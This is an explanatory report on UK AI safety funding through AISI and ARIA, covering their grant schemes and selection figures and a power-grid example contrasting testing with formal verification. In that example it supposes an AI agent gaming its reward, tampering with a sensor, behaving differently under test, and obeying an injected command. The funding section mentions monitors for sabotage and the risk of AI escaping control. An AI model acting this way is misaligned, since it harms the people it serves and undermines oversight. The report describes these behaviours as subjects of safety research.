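# How the UK's AI Security Institute and ARIA fund AI safety research

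## The two funders and the two kinds of research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are two British public bodies that pay outside researchers to make artificial intelligence safer. AISI is part of central government and is best known for testing advanced AI models. It has also run three funding schemes: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. ARIA funds high-risk research across many sciences. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million for research that uses AI to help prove mathematically that software and machinery will behave as required.

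It is partly true, as is often said, that AISI pays for experiments on current models and ARIA pays for mathematics. But AISI's Alignment Project also called for a good deal of theory, and ARIA turned Safeguarded AI towards tools and cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026. Judging how well the distinction holds requires some knowledge of how each body works and of what an experiment or a proof can establish about an AI system.

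### AISI: a research body inside a ministry

The government launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Startups Magazine, the institute also increased its focus on security at that time, including through a new team on criminal misuse of AI that works with the Home Office.

AISI is a directorate, which means a division of a government department with no separate legal existence. Until 2026 that department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke DSIT up, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. It took no Act of Parliament to do this. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced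 with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it lists work on safeguards and alignment alongside its evaluations. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in its annual report that by July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and signed access agreements with the major developers. That access is fragile, as the Trump administration showed when it barred testing bodies outside the United States from American frontier models. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech on 12 October 2026 that AISI had since resumed testing, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security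 Plans*).

AISI is part of a government department, so ministers answer for it in Parliament and it must follow the usual rules on public purchasing and freedom of information. ARIA differs on nearly all of these points.

### ARIA: an agency with its own Act

ARIA formally came into being in January 2023 under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, which made it a body corporate separate from the Crown. It is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. ARIA hires scientists or engineers as programme directors, who each design a programme and steer its spending.

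Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA "give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. According to the official notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), ARIA is expected to fully realise only a small fraction of its goals. The Act uses the word "may", so it permits ARIA to favour such research but doesn't require it, although ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, writes in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) that the Act mandates a high appetite for risk. However, DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which sets out how ARIA and its sponsoring department deal with each other, asks for a conventional attitude to legal, operational and information risks.

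Ministers keep some control over ARIA. They fund it and can attach conditions to the money. They appoint the chair and most other non-executive board members, and can give ARIA binding directions when they think national security requires it. They can block or remove an executive board member only on national security grounds, though the Secretary of State chose the first chief executive. They cannot dissolve the agency until 2032, ten years after the Act passed.

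Under the framework agreement, ARIA rather than ministers chooses its portfolio of programmes. In the UK government's *ARIA independence agreement*, the four governments of the United Kingdom commit not to direct ARIA's funding. In an early policy paper, the UK government expected individual programme managers to have significant autonomy over investments, with or without peer review.

ARIA's awards to US companies caused a dispute in 2026. *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, by the journalists Amin and Wichers, reports that £52 million in awards, out of about £400 million, went to twelve companies based or headquartered in the United States. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how such awards met the Act's aims. The Act requires only that ARIA "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK, and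 allows it to fund work anywhere. When an MP raised foreign awards in May 2026, Narayan replied that Parliament had set ARIA up to fund research independently, and that more than 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026).

ARIA is also exempt from procurement law, the rules on how public bodies advertise and award contracts. The 2022 Act exempted it from the regulations then in force. The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) lists it as an excluded authority alongside MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the relevant section took effect in February 2025. The exemption matters when ARIA buys research or services under contract, but not when it makes a true grant, because procurement law does not cover true grants by any public body.

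The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request documents from public authorities, does not cover ARIA either. ARIA must still answer requests under the Environmental Information Regulations. The framework agreement said so in 2023, but Amin and Wichers report that their publication, Democracy for Sale, later won a legal challenge over this. ARIA also has to publish who receives its programme funding, except where national security is at risk. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public spending for Parliament, examines its accounts. Outsiders can therefore find out whom ARIA funded much more easily than why it rejected other applicants.

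### The budgets

Before its abolition, DSIT published research budgets up to 2029/30. In millions of pounds, they give the two bodies the following:

| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The spending plans that DSIT put to Parliament for 2026–27 contain the same £220 million for ARIA.

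Neither row measures spending on AI safety grants. AISI's money also pays for its own researchers and testing. Safeguarded AI is one of 15 programmes ARIA had by March 2026, on subjects from brain implants to weather observation. ARIA also does not try to spend its full allowance, and says it scales, changes or stops programmes during the year as results come in. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million, including £128.5 million on research and development, against a limit of £183.9 million.

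AISI's row is already out of date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) recorded that the Budget confirmed the sum days later. That is half of AISI's £240 million allocation for the four years from 2026/27. The Treasury gave no period for the money, so nobody can yet calculate an annual figure. It said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants to outsiders.

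The same package listed nothing for ARIA. It did fund related work, with £60 million for a research procurement scheme that covers AI security and assurance as well as health care, and £25 million for a challenge fund for firms working on AI and cyber security.

### Testing and proving, on a power grid

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists balancing an energy grid as one setting where Safeguarded AI might prove useful. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current, normally 50 hertz in Britain, starts to fall. If it falls far enough, equipment disconnects and customers lose power. Suppose the grid's operators hand part of the balancing to an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself. The agent reads forecasts, charges and discharges large batteries, and can ask for some customers to be cut off in an emergency.

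*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The grid operators want everybody to have power at a reasonable cost. If they train the agent with a score that rewards steady frequency and low cost, it may learn to cut off the same small town every winter evening, because the score contains no penalty for that. Official descriptions of alignment are a little less precise. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it both as AI behaving "as designed" and as AI acting in our interests. The agent that cuts off the town does exactly what its score rewards, which saves money but doesn't serve the public's interests.

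*Empirical research* means running experiments on existing AI models or observing their use. An experimenter would put the agent in charge of a simulated grid and try to make it fail. They would test whether it cuts off the town, whether it changes the frequency sensor's reading instead of fixing the grid when it can alter the sensor, whether it behaves better when its instructions hint that this is a test, and whether it obeys a hostile command hidden in a weather bulletin.

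Such tests find real faults, including faults nobody had thought to define beforehand, but they are weaker evidence that no other faults exist. If the agent gets through *n* independent simulated evenings without a blackout, testers can be 95% confident that the true chance of a blackout is below roughly 3/*n* per evening. For 3,000 evenings that is one in a thousand, which still allows a blackout about every three years. The bound holds only if real evenings resemble the simulated ones and the agent does not act differently when it detects that the grid is real.

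*Theoretical research* learns by defining a problem mathematically and proving results about it. *Formal verification* is the branch that proves, with mathematics a computer can check, that a system satisfies a stated property. A verifier starts with a *world model*, an explicit mathematical description of the environment. A very crude one for the grid would be:

M × df/dt = w + u

Here *f* is the frequency and *df/dt* is its rate of change. The constant *M* reflects the inertia of the spinning turbines, *w* is supply minus demand before the agent acts, and *u* is the power the agent adds from its batteries, which is negative when they are charging. The model also assumes that *w* always stays between −*W* and *W*, and that the batteries can supply or absorb *W* instantly.

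The next step is a *specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, such as the frequency always staying between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier then restricts the agent with a simple rule. At 49.6 hertz or below, the batteries must add at least *W*. At 50.4 or above, they must absorb at least *W*. In between, the agent may take any action.

The proof is short. At or below 49.6 hertz, *w* is at least −*W* and *u* is at least *W*, so their sum cannot be negative and the frequency cannot fall any further. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the frequency cannot rise any further at or above 50.4. A grid that starts between those two values therefore stays between them on every evening the model allows, including ones no tester would have thought to simulate. The proof also doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. This is a large part of its appeal,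 because nobody can read a neural network's intentions from its billions of parameters, whereas the rule at the edges needs only a few lines of ordinary code.

The theorem no longer applies if its assumptions are wrong, for example if two big power stations fail at once and the gap exceeds *W*, or if the batteries take a second to respond. The specification is also incomplete, because an agent could satisfy it by cutting off the town to steady the frequency. Verification shifts the difficulty from the AI's behaviour to the accuracy of the model and the completeness of the specification. Experiments are still needed to measure how fast the batteries respond and how large the gap can get.

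Other theoretical work on alignment isn't about a particular grid. A theorist might study a training method and try to prove that any agent trained by it will report its battery reserves honestly, given enough data and computing power. This is an *asymptotic guarantee*. It describes what happens as data and computing power grow without bound, so it may be of little use in predicting the behavior of an agent that an operator can train this year. "Mathematics" in AI safety can mean this kind of work or work like the verified grid controller, and the shorthand about AISI and ARIA tends to conflate the two.

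### The schemes in order

- **January 2023:** ARIA formally comes into being.
- **November 2023:** The government launches the AI Safety Institute.
- **Early 2024:** ARIA publishes its plan for Safeguarded AI.
- **October 2024:** AISI opens the Systemic AI Safety Grants, seed money for protecting the social systems and infrastructure in which people use AI.
- **February 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
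- **Spring 2025:** AISI opens the £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, as reported in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.
- **July 2025:** AISI launches the Alignment Project with over £15 million and ARIA among its backers; AISI and ARIA also sign a collaboration agreement.
- **Late 2025:** ARIA drops its plan to fund specialised AI systems within Safeguarded AI and expands the work on tools.
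- **February 2026:** AISI announces the first Alignment Project grants.
- **May 2026:** ARIA publishes a revised plan for Safeguarded AI, centred on tools and cybersecurity.
- **July 2026:** The government breaks up DSIT and assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **October 2026:** The Budget gives AISI an additional £120 million.
- **By December 2026:** ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects under the revised plan.

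## The Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid researchers to protect hospitals, markets, workplaces and networks from failures of the AI they use and from people who use AI to harm them.

### What "systemic" means

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, distinguishes systemic safety from model safety. People who work on model safety try to make the AI itself less dangerous, for example by measuring its harmful capabilities, while those who work on systemic safety assume that AI will sometimes cause trouble and try to prepare society for it.

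The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) illustrates the difference with misinformation. Retraining a model to give more accurate answers was out of scope, but finding ways for people to trust genuine digital content, even when much AI output is unreliable, was in scope. The same distinction applies to research on cyberattacks. AISI's testers measure how much a model can help an attacker. According to the Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, a systemic project would measure how vulnerable a piece of infrastructure is to such an attack and look for ways to strengthen it, possibly with AI.

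If an AI agent that balances a power grid learned to cut off the same town every winter evening, a model-safety researcher would study the agent. A systemic-safety researcher would ask how many grid operators depend on the same agent, whether their engineers could still balance the grid if it stopped working, and whether anybody warns other operators about what happened to the town. AISI suggested all three subjects to applicants: over-reliance on AI, contingency plans for its failure, and sharing information about incidents.

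Its other suggestions included trading tools that collude without any human intending it, fake evidence in court, transport systems that all fail at once, and the pricing of insurance against rare catastrophes. AISI wanted work on AI that society might be using in two to five years, and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that could take much longer to arrive.

AISI deliberately kept the grants broad. It employed people who could test models, but knew much less about how courts or clinics would cope with them. One of its stated goals was to "crowdsource ideas" about what could go wrong and how to measure it. Another was to build a research community, partly by funding groups it had underestimated or barely knew about.

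### The money, and the second phase

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the scheme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* said that the most promising proposals would grow into longer-term projects and could receive more money. Labour won the general election that July and kept the scheme. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that when the scheme opened in October, the first phase had £4 million for about 20 projects, with the other £4.5 million to follow in later phases. Twenty grants at the maximum of £200,000 would total £4 million, but AISI has listed only the winners, not the size of each grant.

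The second phase was central to the design. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that one of the main tests of the first phase would be whether it found promising directions for larger grants in the second. There is no public sign that the second phase opened. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its blog posts up to late October 2026, lists a post on the 20 winners but none on another round. The index is incomplete, as it omits a mid-2025 post about changes to the Challenge Fund, but AISI could hardly have given out £4.5 million through an open competition without advertising it somewhere.

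AISI continued to work on the subject. It made "societal resilience" one of the Challenge Fund's priorities in March 2025, and that July its *Navigating the uncharted* set out an approach to studying AI in real-world use. AISI may have decided that these would replace the second phase, although it has not said so.

### From over 300 applications to 20 awards

Applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024). The project lead had to work for an eligible organisation in the UK, which could be a university, company, charity or public body. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Each person could lead only one application. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first.

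AISI ran the competition with two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds universities, and Innovate UK, which mostly funds businesses, handled the reviewing and the paperwork.

More than 150 outside reviewers read over 300 applications and shortlisted 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. That is at most 27% of applications. AISI had warned that it might use partial randomisation at this stage, which means deciding some applications by chance. Funders that do this usually draw lots among applications with very similar scores, because they consider small differences between reviewers' scores to be mostly noise. The announcement of the winners doesn't mention whether AISI did so.

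The 82 teams then had until 9 January 2025 to send detailed budgets and information about their partners. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, compared their proposals on merit and potential impact. The panel made recommendations, but AISI made the final choice. AISI had told applicants that it would also consider the programme's objectives, so it could turn down a strong proposal to get a more varied list.

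AISI chose 20 of the 82, or 24%. It has not published the panel's recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it followed them. Fewer than 7% of all applicants won a grant.

The grants ran for 12 months, and AISI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances connected with equality law. A university can take several months to hire a researcher, so this limit probably suited teams that already had their staff. Funded teams had to report every quarter, attend AISI's workshops and explain any spending that differed from the plan by more than 5%. They kept the intellectual property but had to release any software under an open-source licence.

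AISI announced the awards on 3 April 2025. A university is the first organisation listed on 17 of the 20 projects, even though AISI had also invited businesses and civil society groups to apply. The first organisations listed on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; Newton's Tree, a health technology company; and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work. Oxford, already well known in AI safety, leads three projects, but AISI also funded organisations less familiar in the field, such as Coventry, Ulster and the Health and Safety Executive.

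### The 20 projects by method

AISI published the projects' titles and a line or so on each theme, but not the proposals. Sorting them by their apparent main method gives this rough count:

| Main method | Projects | Subjects and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Social research | 8 | Disinformation during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); AI in the public sector (Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin); skills for working with AI-run machinery (King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics); learning from incidents (Nottingham); AI safety in the workplace (Queen Mary); high-hazard industries (Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square); AI in wearable devices (Glasgow, Edinburgh); resilience and accountability (East Anglia, Sussex) |
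| Experiments on models | 6 | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); agents playing games (Edinburgh); cooperation among AI agents (King's College London); agents in telecoms (Leeds); models that work out where a photograph was taken (Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology); AI-generated data for developing self-driving vehicles (Coventry) |
| Technical design | 5 | An AI guide for investment strategies (Edinburgh); oversight of language models in clinics (Newton's Tree); confidential computing for AI (Imperial); agents that check information (Oxford, McGill, Mila); AI agents in judicial decisions (Ulster) |
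| Conceptual work | 1 | AI and hard choices (Oxford) |

Four of these projects are hard to classify. Coventry's could be an analysis of risks rather than a set of experiments, and those at Ulster, Glasgow and East Anglia could each involve a good deal of model testing. Depending on how these four are classified, between five and nine of the 20 projects are experiments on models.

Four projects give a sense of the range.

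Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford study agents that operate a computer as a person would, by opening files, clicking buttons and running programs. An agent with access to somebody's operating system can do more harm than a chatbot, such as deleting their work or sending their passwords to a stranger. The project's title lists "formulations, evaluations, and certification". A formulation states precisely what counts as unsafe behaviour, and an evaluation tests whether an agent behaves that way. Certification in machine learning usually means a mathematical bound on what a system will do across a range of inputs. This project looks the most like AISI's own testing, but it also seems to include something close to proof.

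In the Alan Turing Institute's project, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell set out to investigate how AI-generated content can worsen public disorder after a security incident. Suppose that an hour after an attack, a fake recording circulates in which a police officer names an innocent man as the suspect. A more accurate model would not help, because whoever made the recording wanted it to be false. The harm depends on how quickly the police can correct the claim, whether social media companies slow its spread, and whether people believe the correction. Researchers can study all of these without experimenting on a model.

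Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham is to develop processes for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Aviation has had such processes for decades. Specialist investigators establish why an aircraft crashed or nearly crashed, and publish their findings so that every airline can act on them. Hospitals that use the same diagnostic software have no equally well-established process. If one finds that the software misses a certain kind of tumour, the others may have to find out for themselves.

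*AI and Hard Choices*, by the Oxford roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, is the most theoretical project on the list. Many AI systems choose between options by giving each one a number, its *utility*, and picking the option with the highest. Since two numbers are either equal or one is larger, such a system must treat any two options as either equally good or one better than the other. Chang has long argued that two options can also be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

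The argument turns on small improvements. Suppose the grid agent has to cut off either a factory or a school for an hour, and that neither choice is better. Call the first option *A* and the second *B*. Now let *A*⁺ be the same as *A* except that the factory gets its power back one minute sooner, which is clearly a little better than *A*. If *A* and *B* were exactly equal, their utilities would be too, and it would follow that:

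u(*A*⁺) > u(*A*) = u(*B*)

*A*⁺ would then have to be better than *B*. But one minute of factory time hardly seems enough to make it better. Anyone who agrees, and who also thinks that neither *A* nor *B* is better, cannot express their values by giving each option one number. Some philosophers reply that "better" is vague in such cases, and that no new relation is needed to explain them.

The idea could be useful because an agent that recognised a hard choice could hand it back to a person instead of acting on a tiny difference between two scores. But the project is an odd fit for the scheme, because it would change how an AI system makes decisions, and AISI had told applicants that it did not want work on the models themselves.

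The largest group of projects on this list studies workers, officials, regulators and the public. Much of that research is empirical in that it collects evidence, and AISI's chair Ian Hogarth spoke of "building up empirical evidence" when the scheme opened, as Computer Weekly reported. But the evidence is mostly about institutions. The five design projects aim to build things, and the Oxford philosophy project needs no data. The usual shorthand for AISI's work, "empirical work on current models", is therefore a poor description of the first scheme it ran.

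### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name and a month before it announced the systemic winners. The fund had £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* linked the fund to the institute's new focus on security. According to the same document, AISI would judge proposals on their potential impact and give priority to work that would not happen without the grant.

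Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four priority areas:

- **Safeguards** are measures that stop people from getting dangerous help out of a model, such as training it to refuse. Attackers keep looking for ways around them.
- **Control** means monitoring an AI system that acts by itself and stepping in when necessary. Good controls should work even if the system's aims are bad.
- **Alignment** covers work on the aims themselves.
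- **Societal resilience** is close to what AISI had called systemic safety.

The first three are about models and how people supervise them, and AISI's own staff already worked on all three. AISI published principles for testing safeguards in February 2025 and a paper on evaluating control measures in April. In November, it reported on tests for misalignment in several of Anthropic's Claude models.

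AISI used the Systemic Grants to ask outsiders what it should worry about. By the time it opened the Challenge Fund, it had a list of problems and wanted help with the gaps in its own research. In June 2025 it rewrote the fund's priorities to match its research agenda more closely, as *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced. AISI bases that agenda on the risks it studies itself, including cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, and AI systems that escape human control.

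This is why the fund's questions are so close to AISI's testing. If an outside team invented a monitor that reads everything an AI agent does and flags possible sabotage, AISI could try it on the next model it tests and would soon know whether the agent could get past it. AISI told applicants that their research could feed into "real world model testing". A training course for trade unionists, however good, has no comparable use for a model tester.

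Applicants also dealt with AISI much more directly. They began with a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers became their *research sponsor* and helped them turn it into a full proposal, which typically took four to six weeks. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), the official grant notice, does not mention outside reviewers or a research council. A sponsor can steer a project towards something AISI will use, and can keep a good idea from being rejected because the application was clumsy. But proposals may drift towards what AISI's staff already believe. The systemic grants had some protection against this because 150 outsiders read the applications.

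The Challenge Fund was open to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, whereas the Systemic Grants needed a British lead but accepted companies. The government had said that AISI would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but under the published timetable the process could take 28 to 30 weeks, with up to 12 to shortlist an applicant, up to 12 more to decide on the full proposal, and time in between to draft it.

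The payment terms also caused trouble. AISI first planned to pay only after a project had finished and it had approved the final report, though it would consider part payments at agreed milestones case by case. A small charity with a £200,000 grant might have had to cover a year's salaries before it received anything. After three months, over a hundred applications and some complaints, AISI switched to paying monthly in arrears. The same charity would then have to cover about £17,000 at a time on a 12-month project. AISI kept the two stages and the monthly payments for the Alignment Project.

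Nobody outside AISI can easily check what the Challenge Fund funded. A notice on the government's contracts website, which AISI last edited in October 2025, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025 and names no winners (AI Security Institute, 2025). AISI's blog index lists the systemic awards and the first Alignment Project grants but no Challenge Fund awards, though AISI may have made some without announcing them there. On paper, the Challenge Fund is the AISI scheme that best fits the phrase "experiments on current models", but there is no public list of its projects to confirm this. It closed shortly after AISI launched the Alignment Project, a larger fund that included two of the Challenge Fund's four areas, alignment and control.

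## How the Alignment Project raised its money and chose its grants

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, up to five times the Challenge Fund's limit, and was willing to consider larger ones. This time, other governments, companies and philanthropies shared the cost.

### From £15 million to £27 million

Nine partners joined AISI at the launch: ARIA, UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. CIFAR runs part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research. The UK government put the total funding at over £15 million, and the Government of Canada (2025) put it at £15.9 million.

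Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said at the launch that the agency was particularly excited about mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which would complement Safeguarded AI. The launch announcement doesn't give ARIA's share of the money.

In February 2026, the Alignment Project added six partners and £12 million, bringing its total funding to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new partners were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

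The only other cash contribution with a published figure is the C$1 million that the Canadian AI Safety Institute pledged through CIFAR, about £550,000 at the exchange rate implied by the Canadian announcement. That and OpenAI's grant make up less than a quarter of the £27 million. Neither AISI nor the government said in its announcement how much came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences or the British taxpayer.

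Canada's money was only for Canadian research, according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the money funds four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total. Extending all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32 million, which is more than the $1M commitment, so CIFAR would have to drop some projects or find more money.

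### Cash, computing credits and venture investment

The totals are hard to interpret because the Project offered computing credits and venture investment as well as cash.

Amazon offered up to £5 million in credits for its cloud computers. Training and testing large models needs more computing power than most university departments can afford, so credits can make experiments possible that a salary alone would not, though they are of little use to a theorist who works with pen and paper. Suppliers normally value credits at the price a customer would pay, which can be well above what the computing costs the supplier.

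It isn't clear whether the credits count towards the £15 million. Davidson lists them as an addition to the fund, but the Canadian government names Amazon among the backers whose investment made up the £15.9 million. The 60 projects received an average of £450,000 each if the £27 million was all cash, or about £370,000 in cash if it included £5 million in credits.

Universities and non-profit organisations received grants, while venture investment was for companies. A company might instead get money from a private investor in exchange for a share of its ownership, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a list of answers for applicants. British subsidy law is one reason to treat companies separately, because a business that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years might not be eligible for another. AISI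 published no target for venture investment, and its February announcement doesn't name any company that received it.

The fund was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original £15 million (about $20 million) with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The article disclosed that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. But even at £27 million, the Alignment Project had less than half of Safeguarded AI's £59 million.

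### How AISI chose 60 projects from over 800

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, six weeks after the launch. Researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and companies anywhere in the world could apply. AISI was willing to match independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them. PhD students could not lead a project unless their university employed them.

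The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants 500 words on the first form to describe the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants could also list up to five earlier pieces of relevant work by their team.

AISI judged these forms on five criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether the project serves the fund's aims and states its problem clearly.
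- **Feasibility:** whether the team can reach its goals within the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** whether the idea goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- **Actionability:** whether the project will produce tangible results that somebody can use.
- **Team and resources:** whether these people, with this budget, are likely to deliver.

An application had to pass all five. AISI's research sponsors carried out this first review, and the timetable gave them one week. AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. To finish on time, the sponsors would have had to review about 160 applications per working day. AISI has not said whether they met the deadline.

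The sponsors' review left 101 proposals. Each team then had four weeks to write a full application with its sponsor's help. According to AISI's announcement of the winners, this meant improving the budget, the work plan and the "theory of change" (how the research would lead to safer AI). Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback.

Sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the full applications. AISI told applicants this was to prevent "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI promised only that the panel would be independent of the sponsors, not of AISI itself. The announcement doesn't name the panel's members.

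AISI had planned to tell applicants the result by 19 November 2025. It announced the 60 winners three months later, although applicants may have heard sooner. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

An applicant's overall chance of success was about the same as in the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but AISI made the deepest cut at a different point:

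| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (at most 27%) | 101 (at most 13%) |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Share of shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Share of all applications funded | Under 7% | At most 7.5% |
| Who reviewed the first stage | Over 150 outside reviewers | AISI's research sponsors |

In the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers rejected about seven in every eight applications, and most of the remaining teams won grants. The separate panel could block a weak proposal that a sponsor favoured, but it could not reinstate a good one that the sponsors had rejected based on 500 words.

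AISI's alignment researchers know the subject well, and few outside reviewers do. The short form also saved hundreds of unsuccessful teams from writing a full proposal. But as with the Challenge Fund, AISI's staff could favour proposals that fit what they already believed. This was a particular risk for a fund meant to attract ideas from people who had never worked on alignment.

### Whether the rules suited long-range theory

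AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments and would consider both immediate and long-term results, but some of its criteria favoured predictable work. The feasibility criterion required applicants to state the outcomes they expected. For actionability, AISI asked in *How to apply* for results that could contribute to real applications, policy or the development of safe AI, and told applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators.

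Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that a certain training method will make the AI agent on the power grid report its battery reserves honestly. The proof needs three steps, and the mathematician thinks that each has an even chance of working, whatever happens with the others. The chance that the whole proof works is:

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

An experimenter who proposes to run the agent through 3,000 simulated evenings and count its false reports will almost certainly finish. The proof could be far more than eight times as valuable as the experiment, because it would cover every agent trained by that method. But a reviewer who asks whether each team will achieve its stated goal would choose the experiment. An application had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea couldn't make up for a low chance of success.

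The mathematician can avoid this problem by promising a paper instead of a proof. The paper would explain how far the proof got and why any step failed. AISI accepted research papers as results, and a sponsor who understood the mathematics could help plan the work this way. A clear explanation of why a method cannot guarantee honesty would also be useful to anyone considering that method.

Milestone payments raise a similar difficulty. Each monthly payment follows a report on the team's agreed milestones. If a team agrees to prove a step by March and the step turns out to be false, it can report only that result. Under the published rules, payment depends on submitting the report, and AISI does not say that it would withhold money after an honest failure. But if a team cannot complete its project, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back unless there are "valid reasons".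 A false conjecture ought to count as one, although the rules don't mention that case.

The length of the grants was probably a bigger obstacle. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. Four months can be enough to test an existing model, but a mathematician new to alignment could spend that long learning what others have already tried. AISI did say that the four-to-six-month recommendation was not strict and that teams could ask for time to hire.

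Theorists still won grants, including mathematicians, economists and specialists in learning theory. In statements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised it for seeking provable guarantees. But a list of winners cannot show how many theorists replaced a risky question with a safer one before they applied.

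### Company money and independence

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sell advanced AI or the computing power that runs it. The Alignment Project pays researchers to study how such systems could go wrong and how to prevent it. The worry is that a company could steer money towards research that suits its plans, or away from research that might show its safety methods don't work.

A company could have this effect without interfering in any particular grant. Researchers who hope for more money may avoid awkward questions. Officials may feel the same pressure, and AISI's position is unusually delicate because it also tests these companies' models and relies on the companies for access to them.

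OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* partly addresses this worry. The company said that its grant allowed AISI to fund more projects that had already passed review, and neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. This is plausible because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. At the average of £450,000 per project, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant.

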